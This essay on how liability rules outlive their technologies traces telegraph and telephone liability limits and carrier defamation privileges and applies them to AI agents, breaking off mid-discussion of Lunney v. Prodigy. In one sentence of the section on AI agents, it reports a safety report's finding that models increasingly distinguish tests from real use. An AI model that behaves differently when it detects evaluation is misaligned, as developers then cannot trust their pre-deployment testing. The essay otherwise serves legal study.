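# How liability rules outlive the technology they were written for, and how to draft AI liability rules that do not

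## What a liability rule assumes about a technology and how it gets extended

A liability rule sets out who must pay for a harm and on what conditions. Many of these rules come from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, and others come from statutes and contracts. Courts and legislatures tend to write them for a particular machine or business, such as the railway, the telegraph or the website. When a new technology arrives that does the older one's job and more, lawyers use the rule they already have. Whether it still makes sense depends on facts about the older technology, which the courts or legislatures that wrote the rule may never have recorded.

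### One broken brake cable under five rules

Suppose a shop rents out bicycles. A brake cable snaps on a hill and the rider breaks a wrist, which costs $8,000 in treatment and lost wages.

Under negligence, the rider recovers only by showing that the shop failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because nobody had checked the cable for months. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the test as comparing the care the injurer took with a level the courts choose, often called due care. Under strict liability, the shop pays even if a mechanic checked the cable that morning. An immunity bars the claim even if the mechanic saw the fraying and sent the bicycle out anyway. A safe harbour protects the shop only if it meets stated conditions, such as logging an inspection every month. A liability cap allows the claim but limits the sum, so with a $1,000 cap on an $8,000 loss, the rider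 bears $7,000.

These rules also affect what the shop does before anyone gets hurt. Let *x* be the money spent on care per bicycle each season, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident causes $8,000 of harm. Skipping inspection costs nothing and leaves a 2% chance of an accident, monthly inspection costs $40 and leaves 0.5%, and weekly inspection costs $130 and leaves 0.2%. The totals are $160, $80 and $146, so monthly inspection is best. The shop, however, considers only the part of the total that it has to pay itself.

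| What the shop expects to pay per bicycle | Strict liability | Negligence, or a safe harbour for monthly inspection | Strict liability capped at $1,000 | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | $160 | $160 | $20 | $0 |
| Monthly inspection | $80 | $40 | $45 | $40 |
| Weekly inspection | $146 | $130 | $132 | $130 |

Strict liability and negligence both lead the shop to inspect monthly, though under negligence the riders carry the remaining $40 of expected injury. Under the cap or the immunity, the cheapest course is to inspect nothing. (A cap above roughly $2,700 would bring monthly inspection back, so the level of a cap matters as much as its existence.)

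According to Shavell (2018), American courts impose strict liability for a dangerous activity only if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake, since it excludes every common dangerous activity. This requirement is especially odd for technology, because a new machine is uncommon when it appears and becomes common if it succeeds. An activity could therefore stop being subject to strict liability just because more people took it up.

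Defective products have their own strict liability rule, which does not require proof of carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, an injured person generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The rule applies only to products, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is one.

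### The facts underneath

Whether each of the five rules suits an activity depends largely on who can foresee a danger and who can prevent it cheaply. The law of workplace injuries shows how both can change. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) begins with *Priestley v. Fowler*, an English case about a servant and an overloaded van. The judge reasoned that the servant was at least as well placed as the master to know about the load, and that making the master pay would encourage servants to be careless. In 1842 a Massachusetts court applied similar logic to railways in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad*, holding that the company did not have to pay for workers' injuries because they had assumed the risks of the job.

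Perhaps railway workers were best placed to keep each other safe in 1842. Power brakes and automatic couplers later gave the companies much of that ability, but the companies had little incentive to use it while their workers bore the losses. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893, half a century after *Farwell*, Congress required the safety equipment and took the assumption-of-risk defence away from railways that ran without it.

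The size of the possible harm matters too. The US Supreme Court upheld a telegraph company's limit on damages in *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894) partly because a clerk could not tell from a coded message how much money depended on it.

Some rules also rest on a belief that an industry needs protection. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) recounts that plaintiffs in early tort cases mainly had to prove that the defendant caused the injury. As industrial machinery multiplied accidents, courts began to require proof of carelessness as well, possibly to protect young industries that seemed vital to the country. The large number of claims and the severity of the new injuries may also explain the change. The law later shifted back toward plaintiffs as strict liability for products grew in the 1960s, then partly away from them as states limited recovery from the 1980s onward (Congressional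 Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014). The case for protecting an industry is strongest while it is young, but the rules that protect it seldom provide for ending that protection once the industry matures. Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from many claims over their users' posts, is the best-known modern example of a rule open to this criticism.

### Four routes of extension

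Extension means applying a rule to a technology it was not written for. Judges extend rules by analogy. In *Parks v. Alta California Telegraph Co.* (1859), a California court had to decide whether a telegraph company was enough like the postal service to count as a common carrier, a business that must serve all comers and that at common law is liable for lost goods almost regardless of fault. Broad statutory wording can extend a rule before anyone has considered whether it should apply. US copyright law of 1976 was aimed at industry and large-scale bootleggers, but a computer copies an e-book into memory to display it, so the ban on copying can apply to someone reading at home. Businesses extend rules through standard contracts and filed tariffs (schedules of prices and terms that a regulated company lodges with its regulator and that bind its customers), much as the bicycle shop might give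 its first electric-bicycle customer the old form with its $1,000 limit. Lawmakers extend rules by copying them for the new technology. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines, like surface warships, to secure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it, although a submarine had no room to take them aboard.

That last example, the submarine rule, comes from the law of war rather than liability law. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it still technically binds the states that signed it.

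Crootof and Ard observe that lawyers and officials overwhelmingly prefer extending old law to making new law. Extending old law is simpler and takes fewer resources, and people can agree to apply a rule even when they disagree about its purpose. Applying a rule without settling that disagreement is dangerous, because people need to know what a rule is for before they extend it to a new technology.

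The comparison a court picks can decide the case. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled on Aereo, a company that rented subscribers tiny antennas that recorded broadcast television and sent it to their devices. Aereo's lawyers likened the service to a home antenna and video recorder, which earlier decisions had allowed. The majority likened it to cable television and found infringement, while the dissent likened it to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card. Each comparison captures something real about the technology. Crootof and Ard advise asking which traits matter for the particular rule. For example, the fact that wagons and cars both have four wheels is relevant to a law on axles but not to one on speed limits. They also warn that a poor analogy can persist, partly because people value stability and partly because the choice of legal regime influences how the technology develops.

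Extending an old rule to a new technology is not always a mistake. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses describes the typical case as one where nobody asks for clarification, such as traffic rules continuing to apply to cars with electric windows. She also mentions a Massachusetts court that accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier cases had accepted a typed name at the end of a telegram. Unlike what mattered about railway safety, what matters about a signature had not changed, so the extension caused no trouble even though email and telegrams are very different technologies.

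### What an extension can break

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types:

1. New conduct with no suitable rule. There were no traffic laws before there was traffic.
2. Uncertainty about how existing rules apply. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over frozen embryos, one court treated the embryos as children, and the state's highest court eventually held that they were neither persons nor property.
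3. Rules that cover too much or too little. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep it quiet and clean, would catch a silent, harmless vehicle and might miss a noisy one that flies overhead.
4. Obsolete rules, whose justification has gone. Some American states let farmers recover for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, in order to keep the range open for drovers. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, and the same statutes no longer kept the range open.

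Extending a rule is usually a response to the first two types of problem. It supplies a rule where there seemed to be none, or settles whether the old one applies. If the new technology differs from the old in a way that matters to the rule's purpose, the extension creates the third type of problem, and the fourth can follow with time. For example, a rule made for pedal bicycles fits most cases and works badly in a few while pedal bicycles still outnumber electric ones. Once electric bicycles have taken over, nothing the rule was designed for is left.

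Some evidence suggests that misfit is a bigger part of the AI problem than novelty. A literature review that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted used an adapted version of Bennett Moses's scheme to sort fifty existing or future gaps in US regulation caused by AI. It found that 12% were novel, 20% involved obsolescence and a quarter involved poor targeting. The review counted gaps that scholars had described and did not weight them by harm, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

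A rule is calibrated when the burden it puts on a party still matches that party's control over the risk and the size of the harm. Suppose the shop's electric bicycles are faster, so that the same brake failure now causes $40,000 of harm. Monthly inspection then costs society $240 per bicycle in total and weekly inspection costs $210, so weekly inspection is better. But the safe harbour's wording has not changed, so it still protects a shop that inspects monthly, even though that is no longer often enough.

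Rules also fail in the other direction, by requiring precautions that the technology no longer needs. If the next model tests its own brakes before every ride and locks itself when they are worn, a duty to inspect them by hand every week wastes money. Crootof and Ard give real examples from vehicle law, where requirements that brakes be within the driver's reach, or that truck drivers rest ten hours a day, fit badly once no human drives. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this kind of failure, law that suppresses experiment and entrenches incumbents, as the main danger. Drafters who guard against only one kind of failure will tend to cause the other.

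### Rules and standards

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of "standard". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, under which a driver breaks the law by going faster than 65, and no other circumstance counts. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would be a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. A rule might list in advance the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which substances qualify.

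The choice between rules and standards is largely about cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. A rule is therefore worth writing for things that happen constantly, such as the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, while rare and varied situations are better left to a standard.

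A standard can adapt to a changing technology without amendment. When electric bicycles arrive, "reasonable care" can start to require weekly instead of monthly inspection, while a rule that says "inspect every month" stays the same. But Kaplow gives two reasons for caution about relying on this advantage. First, lawmakers can revise rules, and he doubts that tax and environmental law, which are full of detailed rules, change more slowly than the negligence standard does in practice. Second, precedent turns standards into rules. Once a court has held that monthly inspection is reasonable, later shops and judges will treat that as the answer, possibly including judges in cases about a different machine. Bennett Moses likewise notes a tendency to put new things into old categories without thinking through the consequences.

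### Why the question presses now

By late 2026 many AI systems work as agents: a person sets a goal, and the system plans and carries out a long series of steps without approval for each. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The user may see only the result. The developer is better placed to look for dangers in advance, but this has become harder because, according to the report, models more often distinguish a test from real use. The report also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting. A judge with a claim over an agent's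 mistake cannot wait in the same way, and has to decide it using rules that predate agents, such as those for employees, products, websites and hired tools.

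## Finding the reasons behind a rule: the telegraph company's limited liability

The purpose of an old liability rule can be hard to find, because courts often keep applying a rule for decades after they stop discussing why it exists. The law on garbled telegrams is useful for practice because American judges disagreed about the reasons for it and argued over them in detail. The rule that prevailed limited a telegraph company's liability for most mistakes to the price of the telegram.

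### The common carrier question

In October 1856 a creditor in Mokelumne Hill, California, heard that a firm that owed him $1,800 had failed. He telegraphed his agent in Stockton to have the firm's property seized, but the telegraph company did not send the message until the next day, and other creditors got there first. In *Parks v. Alta Cal. Tel. Co.* (1859), the California Supreme Court ruled that he could recover the lost debt from the company if he proved that a prompt message would have saved it. The court described the law of telegraphs as "old rules applied to new circumstances", because it saw carrying a message along a wire as the same kind of obligation as carrying a package along a route. Earlier in the dispute, a California District Court in *Parks v. Alta Telegraph Co.* (1857) had reasoned by analogy to the private postmaster, who at common law was liable for a letter just as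 any other carrier was liable for goods.

A New York court took the opposite view in *Breese v. U.S. Telegraph* (1871). An order to buy $700 of gold had reached the brokers as an order to buy $7,000, and the customers lost money selling the gold. The court held that telegraph companies were not common carriers, so the contract on the company's printed form applied, and it limited the company's liability to the price of the message.

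The legal scholar Gregory Mandel (2007), in *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, warns that existing legal categories may no longer apply when technology raises a new issue. *Guideline I* (2007), an unsigned blog post, makes this argument using *Parks* and *Breese*, in which the courts compared what a telegraph company does with what a carrier does. The post argues that the courts should have asked why the law held carriers strictly liable, and then whether that reason applied to telegraphs. Perhaps the law made carriers pay because they could prevent losses most cheaply. But a telegraph customer could cheaply guard against errors by having the message sent back and compared with the original, a precaution that someone shipping a crate did not have.

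Asking why common carriers are liable is the right question, but it does not by itself settle whether telegraph companies should be liable too. *Decision in a Telegraphic Case*, an early article in *Scientific American*, also reasoned from the basis of carriers' liability but reached the opposite conclusion, that the same rule should apply to telegraph companies. It argued that once a customer hands over a message, the company's employees control everything that happens to it, and that the company faces fewer unforeseeable accidents than a railway does.

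*Parks* was probably decided correctly under either view. The trial court had found gross neglect by the company's agent, so the company would have lost under an ordinary negligence rule too. The carrier label caused trouble because it implied that a telegraph company would also have to pay for mistakes that no amount of care could have prevented. In 1885 the federal Circuit Court for Oregon, in *Abraham and Others v. Western Union Tel. Co.*, described *Parks* as probably the only decision to have gone that far.

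### What $1.15 bought

On June 16, 1887, a Philadelphia wool dealer named Frank Primrose telegraphed his agent in Kansas that he had bought 500,000 pounds of wool. The message was in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought". Somewhere between the stations at Brookville and Ellis, "bay" became "buy". In Morse code the difference between *a* and *u* is one dot. The agent, who had been waiting for orders, bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

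Primrose had paid $1.15. The form he wrote on offered two further levels of protection. For an extra 50% of the price, the company would repeat the message back to the first office for comparison and accept liability of up to fifty times the sum it had received. A customer could also insure the message for an agreed amount by paying the charge for a repeated message plus 1% of the insured amount for distances up to 1,000 miles, or 2% for longer distances. Philadelphia is more than 1,000 miles from western Kansas, so the higher rate would have applied.

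| Protection | What Primrose would have paid | Most the company would have owed | Loss left with Primrose, on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated | $1.15 | $1.15 | about $19,999 |
| Repeated | about $1.73 | $57.50, or $86.25 if the sum received includes the repetition charge | more than $19,900 |
| Repeated and insured for $20,000 | about $401.73 | $20,000 | nothing |

The middle row may be too generous to Primrose, because the form separately excluded errors in coded messages. Repetition was valuable because it caught mistakes, and the compensation that came with it was tiny compared with a loss of this size. With $20,000 at stake, it was worth paying an extra 57.5 cents if the chance of a disastrous error was greater than about 1 in 35,000.

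Insurance was a much worse bargain. A 2% premium equals the expected loss only if one in fifty repeated messages goes wrong badly enough to cause a loss of the full insured amount. Nothing in the case suggests an error rate nearly that high.

In 1894 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two, in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, that Primrose could recover only his $1.15. Unlike the judges in *Parks*, the majority explained why carriers of goods are strictly liable. A carrier has the goods in its hands, which gives it unusual opportunities to steal them or collude with thieves. It can also find out what they are worth and charge accordingly. But nobody can embezzle a telegraph message, the operators can easily make mistakes when they translate it into electrical signals, and only the sender knows how much depends on it.

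That ruled out strict liability, but Primrose was claiming for negligence. The Court accepted that a telegraph company, like a carrier, could not exclude all liability for negligence but could set a reasonable limit on the amount. The majority relied on an earlier case in which a railway's negligence had killed a racehorse worth $15,000. The railway owed no more than $200, the maximum value its contract gave each horse. Western Union, like the railway, had offered a choice, and Primrose, who kept a stack of the company's forms in his office, had signed for the cheaper option.

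The Court gave a second reason, taken from the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). Under that case, someone who breaks a contract owes damages only for losses that follow in the usual course of things, or that both sides could have expected when they made the contract. Western Union's clerks knew that Primrose dealt in wool, but they could not have known that this message was about a purchase, or how large the purchase was. On this reasoning, Primrose would have lost even if the form had contained no clause about repetition.

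The case for two prices is fairly strong. If the company had been liable for every loss, it would have had good reason to repeat every message, and people sending routine news would have had to pay for a check they did not need. Senders knew which messages were important and could pay for repetition only on those. A Kentucky court had made this argument decades earlier, and the Supreme Court quoted it at length.

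### The courts that refused

In *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1871), the Illinois Supreme Court had already rejected a similar clause. A Chicago firm's order to sell 100 shares of Western Union had reached New York as an order to sell 1,000. Buying back the extra 900 cost the firm $729.77. The trial court had awarded it $2.60, the price of the message with interest.

The Illinois judges thought customers got nothing in exchange for accepting the limit, because state law already required the company to transmit messages and the customer had paid for that. They also doubted that customers had much choice. Nothing else was as fast as the telegraph, and the form allowed only a superintendent to agree to insurance, though many stations had no superintendent. The company had the original message and its operators' accounts, so the judges thought it should have to show how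 the mistake happened. If it could not, the jury should presume carelessness.

Maine's highest court reached the same result in *Ayer v. Western Union*. It said it was requiring only ordinary care, not making the company an insurer of every message. The judges asked why a company should charge extra to guard against its own negligence. The Supreme Court answered in *Primrose* that $1.15 was the price of a message sent at the customer's risk, and that a guaranteed message cost more.

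Both positions are coherent, and which is better depends partly on what caused most errors. If it was storms and faulty wires, repetition was a real extra service, but if it was inattentive operators, the company was charging customers to correct its own poor work. A Pennsylvania judge whom the Supreme Court quoted thought that even the greatest care could not always produce accuracy. The Illinois judges thought this was out of date. They wrote that telegraphy was no longer an "infant art" and that, apart from atmospheric trouble, skilled operators with good equipment could send a message from Chicago to New York without error. They added that they had found no more than fifty reported lawsuits over negligence in thirty years and millions of messages. This is weaker evidence than they supposed, because most people whose telegrams went wrong probably lost little or never sued, and the printed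 limit gave them even less reason to sue.

Still, the Illinois judges asked whether an assumption about the technology had expired, which few courts did. In *Abraham*, where "don't sell any wheat" had arrived as "don't sell all wheat", the Circuit Court similarly observed that courts had come to expect more care from telegraph companies as the technology improved. Courts could do this under a negligence standard without any change to the law. Meanwhile, the printed limits became less generous. The form in the Illinois case, from 1866, capped liability for a repeated message at 200 times its price. By 1887, the cap on Primrose's form was 50 times the price.

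### From contract term to federal law

While the limit was a contract term, each state could decide whether to enforce it. That changed in June 1910, when Congress put telegraph, telephone and cable companies under the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated interstate rates. The new law allowed companies to divide messages into classes, expressly including "repeated" and "unrepeated", and to charge a different rate for each.

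Courts then had to decide whether the 1910 Act made the limit enforceable in states that had refused to enforce it. Mississippi's highest court first held that the Act had displaced the state's rule, then reversed itself. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Postal Telegraph-Cable Co. v. Warren-Godwin* (1919). Congress wanted uniform rates, and the Court reasoned that rates would not be uniform if a limit attached to a rate was valid in one state and void in another. It concluded that the power to set a rate for unrepeated messages included the power to set a reasonable limit on liability for them. For messages between states, federal law therefore preempted, or displaced, state rulings like those in Illinois and Maine.

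The Court inferred this outcome from the purpose of uniform rates and from the classes of message listed in the Act, which does not seem to have required it explicitly. The Court also noted that telegraph companies had limited their liability for unrepeated messages for at least forty years before 1910, and it treated this long use of the contract term as a reason to read it into the statute.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Esteve Bros. & Co.* (1921). A firm had sent a message from Spain to New Orleans, and an error on the American land lines caused it a heavy loss. The form used in Spain did not mention the limit, and the senders did not know that Western Union had filed one with the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Court held that the limit bound them anyway, because it was part of a lawful rate and the company could not charge anyone a different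 rate. After *Esteve*, the customer's agreement to the terms, which the majority in *Primrose* had taken trouble to show, no longer mattered.

Then a seller in Alabama offered pecans to a buyer in Louisiana at fifty cents a pound, and Western Union transmitted the price as fifteen. The seller lost $352.10. Alabama's supreme court thought the filed limit covered ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, and a jury then awarded the seller damages. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Priester* (1928), because liability had become part of a rate that the regulator approved, and that rate did not distinguish between degrees of negligence. The Court said that calling the company's fault gross merely added a "vituperative epithet". The pecan offer was in plain English, so an operator could see that it concerned a sale and that the price mattered.

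The tariff in *Priester* offered much cheaper protection than was available to Primrose. It valued every message at $50 unless the sender declared a higher value and paid 0.1% of it. Cover for $20,000 would have cost about $20, compared with $400 in 1887. The pecan seller would have paid about 35 cents extra, apart from any charge for repetition. This supports the argument that customers had a real choice, but it also suggests that the insurance offered to Primrose was badly overpriced.

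### Telegrams about the dying

Meanwhile many state courts were making telegraph companies pay for the mental anguish caused by late or missing telegrams, a harm that the common law had refused to compensate at all. In *Telegraph Torts*, the legal scholar Evelyn Atkinson found more than 800 such suits between 1881 and 1944, usually over a telegram about a relative who was ill or had died. In 1887, for example, William Reese telegraphed his brother-in-law, fifteen miles away in Crawfordsville, Indiana, that Reese's wife was not expected to live. The message took more than twenty days to arrive, long after she had died.

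Traditionally, no one could recover damages for mental suffering alone. The Indiana Supreme Court nevertheless held that Western Union could be liable to Reese because it had failed in a duty it owed as "a servant of the public". By Atkinson's count, eleven states allowed such claims by 1924 and fourteen did not (the tally is approximate, since her list of states that allowed them has twelve names). Most of the courts that allowed them were in rural states in the South and Midwest. Indiana had gone back to refusing them by 1901. Most judges who refused them still agreed that the company owed its customers special care at such moments, but they thought that creating a new kind of damages was the legislature's job. Several legislatures then did so.

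These suits seem to strengthen the Court's foreseeability argument as a principle but weaken it as a general defence of the limit. Western Union could reasonably say that it had no idea what "bay all kinds quo" was worth, but it could not say the same about the importance of a message announcing that somebody's wife was dying. According to a review of Atkinson's work on Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's writing, the courts and legislatures that allowed recovery treated Western Union like a common carrier. Courts had rejected that category for commercial messages, but it was applied to family ones because people relied so much on the company and it plainly knew what was at stake.

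Federal law eventually restricted these suits too. Atkinson cites decisions from 1940 onward in which courts read the 1910 Act as displacing state law on interstate telegrams. The suits stopped as the telephone replaced the telegraph.

### How much the telephone inherited

Telephone companies also filed limits on their liability. In 1940 a California court applied such a limit to a misspelled name in a telephone directory. In 1952 another court applied one to a $25,000 claim by a business whose advertisement Pacific Telephone had left out of the classified pages. Pacific Telephone owed only a reduction in its charge for the advertisement.

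Telephone companies relied on the telegraph cases for legal permission to limit their liability, but their limits worked differently. Congress put both technologies under the same law in 1910, in a clause that covered "telegraph, telephone or cable messages". In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 77406*, a 1970 ruling on telephone companies' liability, the examiner cited *Esteve* first among the cases showing that such limits were lawful for negligence. But a telephone subscriber whose line was down got a credit for the days without service, and could not buy anything equivalent to repetition. In 1965 the commission had also rejected a staff proposal to let customers pay more for insurance against directory errors. Neither the 1970 ruling nor the later court decision about these tariffs traces their wording to Western Union's form.

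The reasons had also changed. The telephone companies gave the commission eight reasons, a few of which would have been familiar in 1894: some errors are inevitable, their causes can be hard to find, and the company does not know what a call is about or what depends on it. But the most influential argument was that if the companies had to pay more in damages, subscribers would have to pay more for service. Regulators limited what the companies could earn and set rates on the assumption that liability would stay low.

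The examiner, Donald Jarvis, largely accepted this for ordinary mistakes. In 1967 Pacific Telephone left out only 895 of about 6.8 million directory listings in California, and made 9,876 directory errors of all kinds. He was less sympathetic where employees knew what would happen if they failed. He gave hypothetical examples in which the customer would get only a credit on the bill under the existing rules. In one, an orthodontist is new to an area and unable to advertise. The company omits the orthodontist's specialty from the directory, promises to correct it, and omits it again the following year. In another, a farmer reports a dead line while forest fires are burning nearby, and the repair crew puts off the job until morning because it would interfere with a coffee break. That night the farmer's house burns down before he can get help.

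The commission adopted Jarvis's solution. Companies would still owe only a credit for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence they would be liable for up to $10,000, or up to $2,000 if their annual revenue was $1 million or less. They also had to tell customers that the limits did not cover fraud, willful misconduct or violations of law. The companies had objected that telling customers this would encourage spurious claims. Jarvis called that position unconscionable, because the companies' practices led customers to believe that the limits covered everything.

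The argument about higher rates was plausible, but nobody worked it out in figures. It is possible to put a rough ceiling on part of the increase. If Pacific Telephone had paid $10,000 for every listing it omitted in 1967, whether or not anyone was at fault, the total would have been $8.95 million, or about $1.65 for each of its 5.4 million subscribers. Paying the same for every directory error would have cost about $18 per subscriber, although few misprints can have done $10,000 of damage. Compensation for service failures would have added to this, and the companies might have faced much larger claims without a cap. Even so, the commission could probably have been more generous to people missing from the directory without raising bills very much.

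The courts strongly protected the commission's choices. Mona Waters, a real estate broker, sued Pacific Telephone for $750,000 over faulty service in the mid-1960s, before the reform. A California statute said that a utility that failed to do what the law required "shall be liable" for all the resulting loss. The California Supreme Court still barred her claim in *Waters v. Pacific Telephone Co.* (1974), with the majority reasoning that a large award would interfere with the commission's policy and the rates it had set. Justice Mosk objected in dissent that the majority was letting an agency's rule override an unambiguous statute. The opinion he adopted also cast doubt on the argument about rates, since a regulator could make shareholders rather than customers pay for bad service.

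Courts normally insist on clear wording before a contract can excuse a party's negligence, partly because a customer who understood the clause might have refused to sign. In a footnote, the majority reasoned that this mattered less for telephone customers, who needed a telephone anyway. *Primrose* had treated the limit as fair in 1894 because the customer had a choice, but by 1974 the customer's lack of choice had become a reason to worry less about how clearly the limit was worded.

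### Checking which reasons survive

This history suggests testing an old rule by listing each reason for it, along with the fact about the technology that makes it a good reason, and then checking whether that fact is still true of the successor technology. Reading the dissents and the decisions of courts that went the other way helps, because the Illinois judges recorded facts about telegraphy that the majority in *Primrose* passed over.

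Here is the test applied to a directory listing and to a hypothetical AI agent that a wool dealer might use today to place orders. The answers for the agent would depend on how its developer had built it.

| Reason for limiting liability | Primrose's telegram | Directory listing, 1970 | AI agent placing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cannot tell what is at stake | True, because the message was in code | Often false, especially after a customer has complained | Often false of the system, which reads the order and may see the price |
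| The customer can check cheaply | True, for 57.5 cents | Mostly false once the company has printed the directory | True only if the agent asks before it buys |
| Care cannot prevent every mistake | Disputed at the time | True, but errors were rare | True for now, and likely to change with each generation |
| A regulator sets prices on the assumption that liability is limited | False until 1910 | True | False, since developers set their own prices |

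Rate regulation, in the last row, did the most to keep the limit in place after the other reasons had weakened. Someone who cites the telegraph and telephone as precedents for capping an AI developer's liability at the price of a subscription would be borrowing a rule whose later justification does not apply. There may be other good arguments for such a cap, such as the difficulty of insuring against very large losses, but they would have to justify it without relying on these precedents.

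The second row is less straightforward. Asking a customer to confirm a large order is the modern equivalent of repeating a telegram, and it takes almost no effort. But in 1887 the customer decided whether to ask for repetition, whereas the developer largely decides whether an agent stops to confirm. If the customer can turn confirmation on and chooses not to, the argument in *Primrose* still has some force. If the developer has left it out, the customer had no easy precaution to take, and the developer is the one who could have prevented the loss.

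If only some of the reasons still hold, a drafter can keep the part of the rule that they support. California did roughly this in 1970, keeping the limit for ordinary errors and loosening it where employees had known what loss their carelessness would cause. The drafter should add any new reason, such as the uniform rates that Congress wanted in 1910, to the list with the fact that supports it, so that a later drafter can tell when that fact is no longer true.

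## Defining who is protected: from telegraph privilege to Section 230

A drafter who knows why a rule should protect somebody still has to define who that is. Defamation law, which compensates people for false statements that damage their reputations, has faced this problem with each new way of passing on other people's words. American courts gave telegraph companies a limited protection from defamation claims, then extended it to telephone companies and to an e-mail provider. In 1996 Congress wrote a much broader protection for the internet. (These rules are separate from the limits on damages for botched telegrams, although the same companies benefited from both.)

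### Publishers, distributors and carriers

Suppose a newspaper prints a reader's letter that falsely accuses a doctor of fraud. The doctor can sue the reader, and perhaps others who helped spread the letter. *Dodging the Communications Decency Act when Analyzing Libel Liability of On-line Services* (Fried, 1999) sorts those others into three groups. A publisher, such as the newspaper, approves the content, so the law treats it much like the author. A distributor, such as a newsstand or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. A carrier, such as a telephone company, only supplies the equipment and does not count as having published anything, even if it knows what a customer is using it for.

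Publishers were once liable regardless of fault. Mirmira (2000), in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co.*, explains that the Supreme Court changed this in the 1960s and 1970s, so that even a private citizen must now show at least negligence. Lawyers also use "publisher" in a broader sense, and this ambiguity later mattered a great deal. In the broader sense, a publisher is anyone responsible enough for spreading a statement to face a claim over it, including a distributor.

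Telegraph companies were hard to classify. Their clerks read each message and passed it on, so the companies published it, but they also had to accept messages from everyone. Courts gave them a qualified privilege, a protection that a company loses if it acts with malice or bad faith.

*O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1940) shows why they thought this necessary. On September 30, 1936, somebody in Boston sent a 1,461-word telegram attacking Thomas O'Brien, a candidate for the Senate and the vice-presidency. O'Brien sued Western Union for delivering it, and lost. Judge Magruder noted that the company's Boston offices had handled 72,626 messages that day. Clerks counted the words and did not study the meaning. If they had to look for libel, they would send doubtful messages to someone with legal training, which would delay urgent telegrams and might show the libel to more people than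 simply delivering it. Judges themselves disagreed about when a citizen could lawfully attack a candidate, so a clerk could hardly be expected to know. Magruder concluded that the company could be liable only in the rare case where an employee knew that a message was fake or that the sender was acting in bad faith.

Other courts expected a little more of the clerks. In 1900 the court in *Nye v. Western Union Tel.* thought a company should refuse a message that was clearly libellous and plainly meant only to defame. Judge Soper's opinion in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950) concerned a telegram that accused a South Carolina health official of causing a woman's death and using political influence to hide it. The court thought a jury could decide whether the abusive wording gave the clerks reason to know that the sender was acting from spite. It ordered a new trial only because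 the jury had seen unrelated telegrams. A plaintiff could therefore sometimes overcome the privilege.

Soper tied the privilege to the company's duty to serve everyone. State law put a $100 penalty on a telegraph company that failed to transmit messages impartially, and federal law prohibited unreasonable discrimination. A company could therefore face a lawsuit whether it sent a message or refused it.

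### From the telephone to e-mail

In 1969 Donald Jackson, a Buffalo radio broadcaster, began urging his listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Anderson complained to New York Telephone, which had leased Jackson the equipment. Its managers called and listened to the recording. One said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but the recordings continued.

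An appeals court sided with Anderson, but New York's highest court reversed in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), adopting Justice Witmer's dissent. Witmer reasoned that when a customer sends a telegram, one clerk communicates it to another, who passes it to the recipient. A telephone caller speaks directly to the listener, so the company publishes nothing, just as a firm that rents out a typewriter does not publish what the customer types. Witmer added that even if the company had published the recording, it would have the telegraph company's qualified privilege. Among his reasons were the privacy and free speech of telephone customers and the cost of investigating whether they were telling the truth. Judge Gabrielli, in a concurrence that one other judge joined, would have ruled only that the company published nothing. He observed that the company's tariff did not allow it to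 disconnect a customer for spreading defamation.

The large number of messages was an important reason for protecting the company in *O'Brien*, but a weak one here, because this company had received a complaint about two telephone numbers and had listened to the recordings. Witmer answered that Jackson kept changing the recordings, so each version would have needed a new investigation. The stronger reasons were that the company played no part in the messages and could not freely refuse the customer.

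Twenty years later, somebody opened accounts with Prodigy, an early online service, in the name of Alex Lunney, a 15-year-old Boy Scout. The impostor sent a scoutmaster an obscene and threatening e-mail and posted two vulgar messages on a Prodigy bulletin board. The police and the Scouts believed Lunney's denial, but nobody identified the impostor, and Lunney sued Prodigy.

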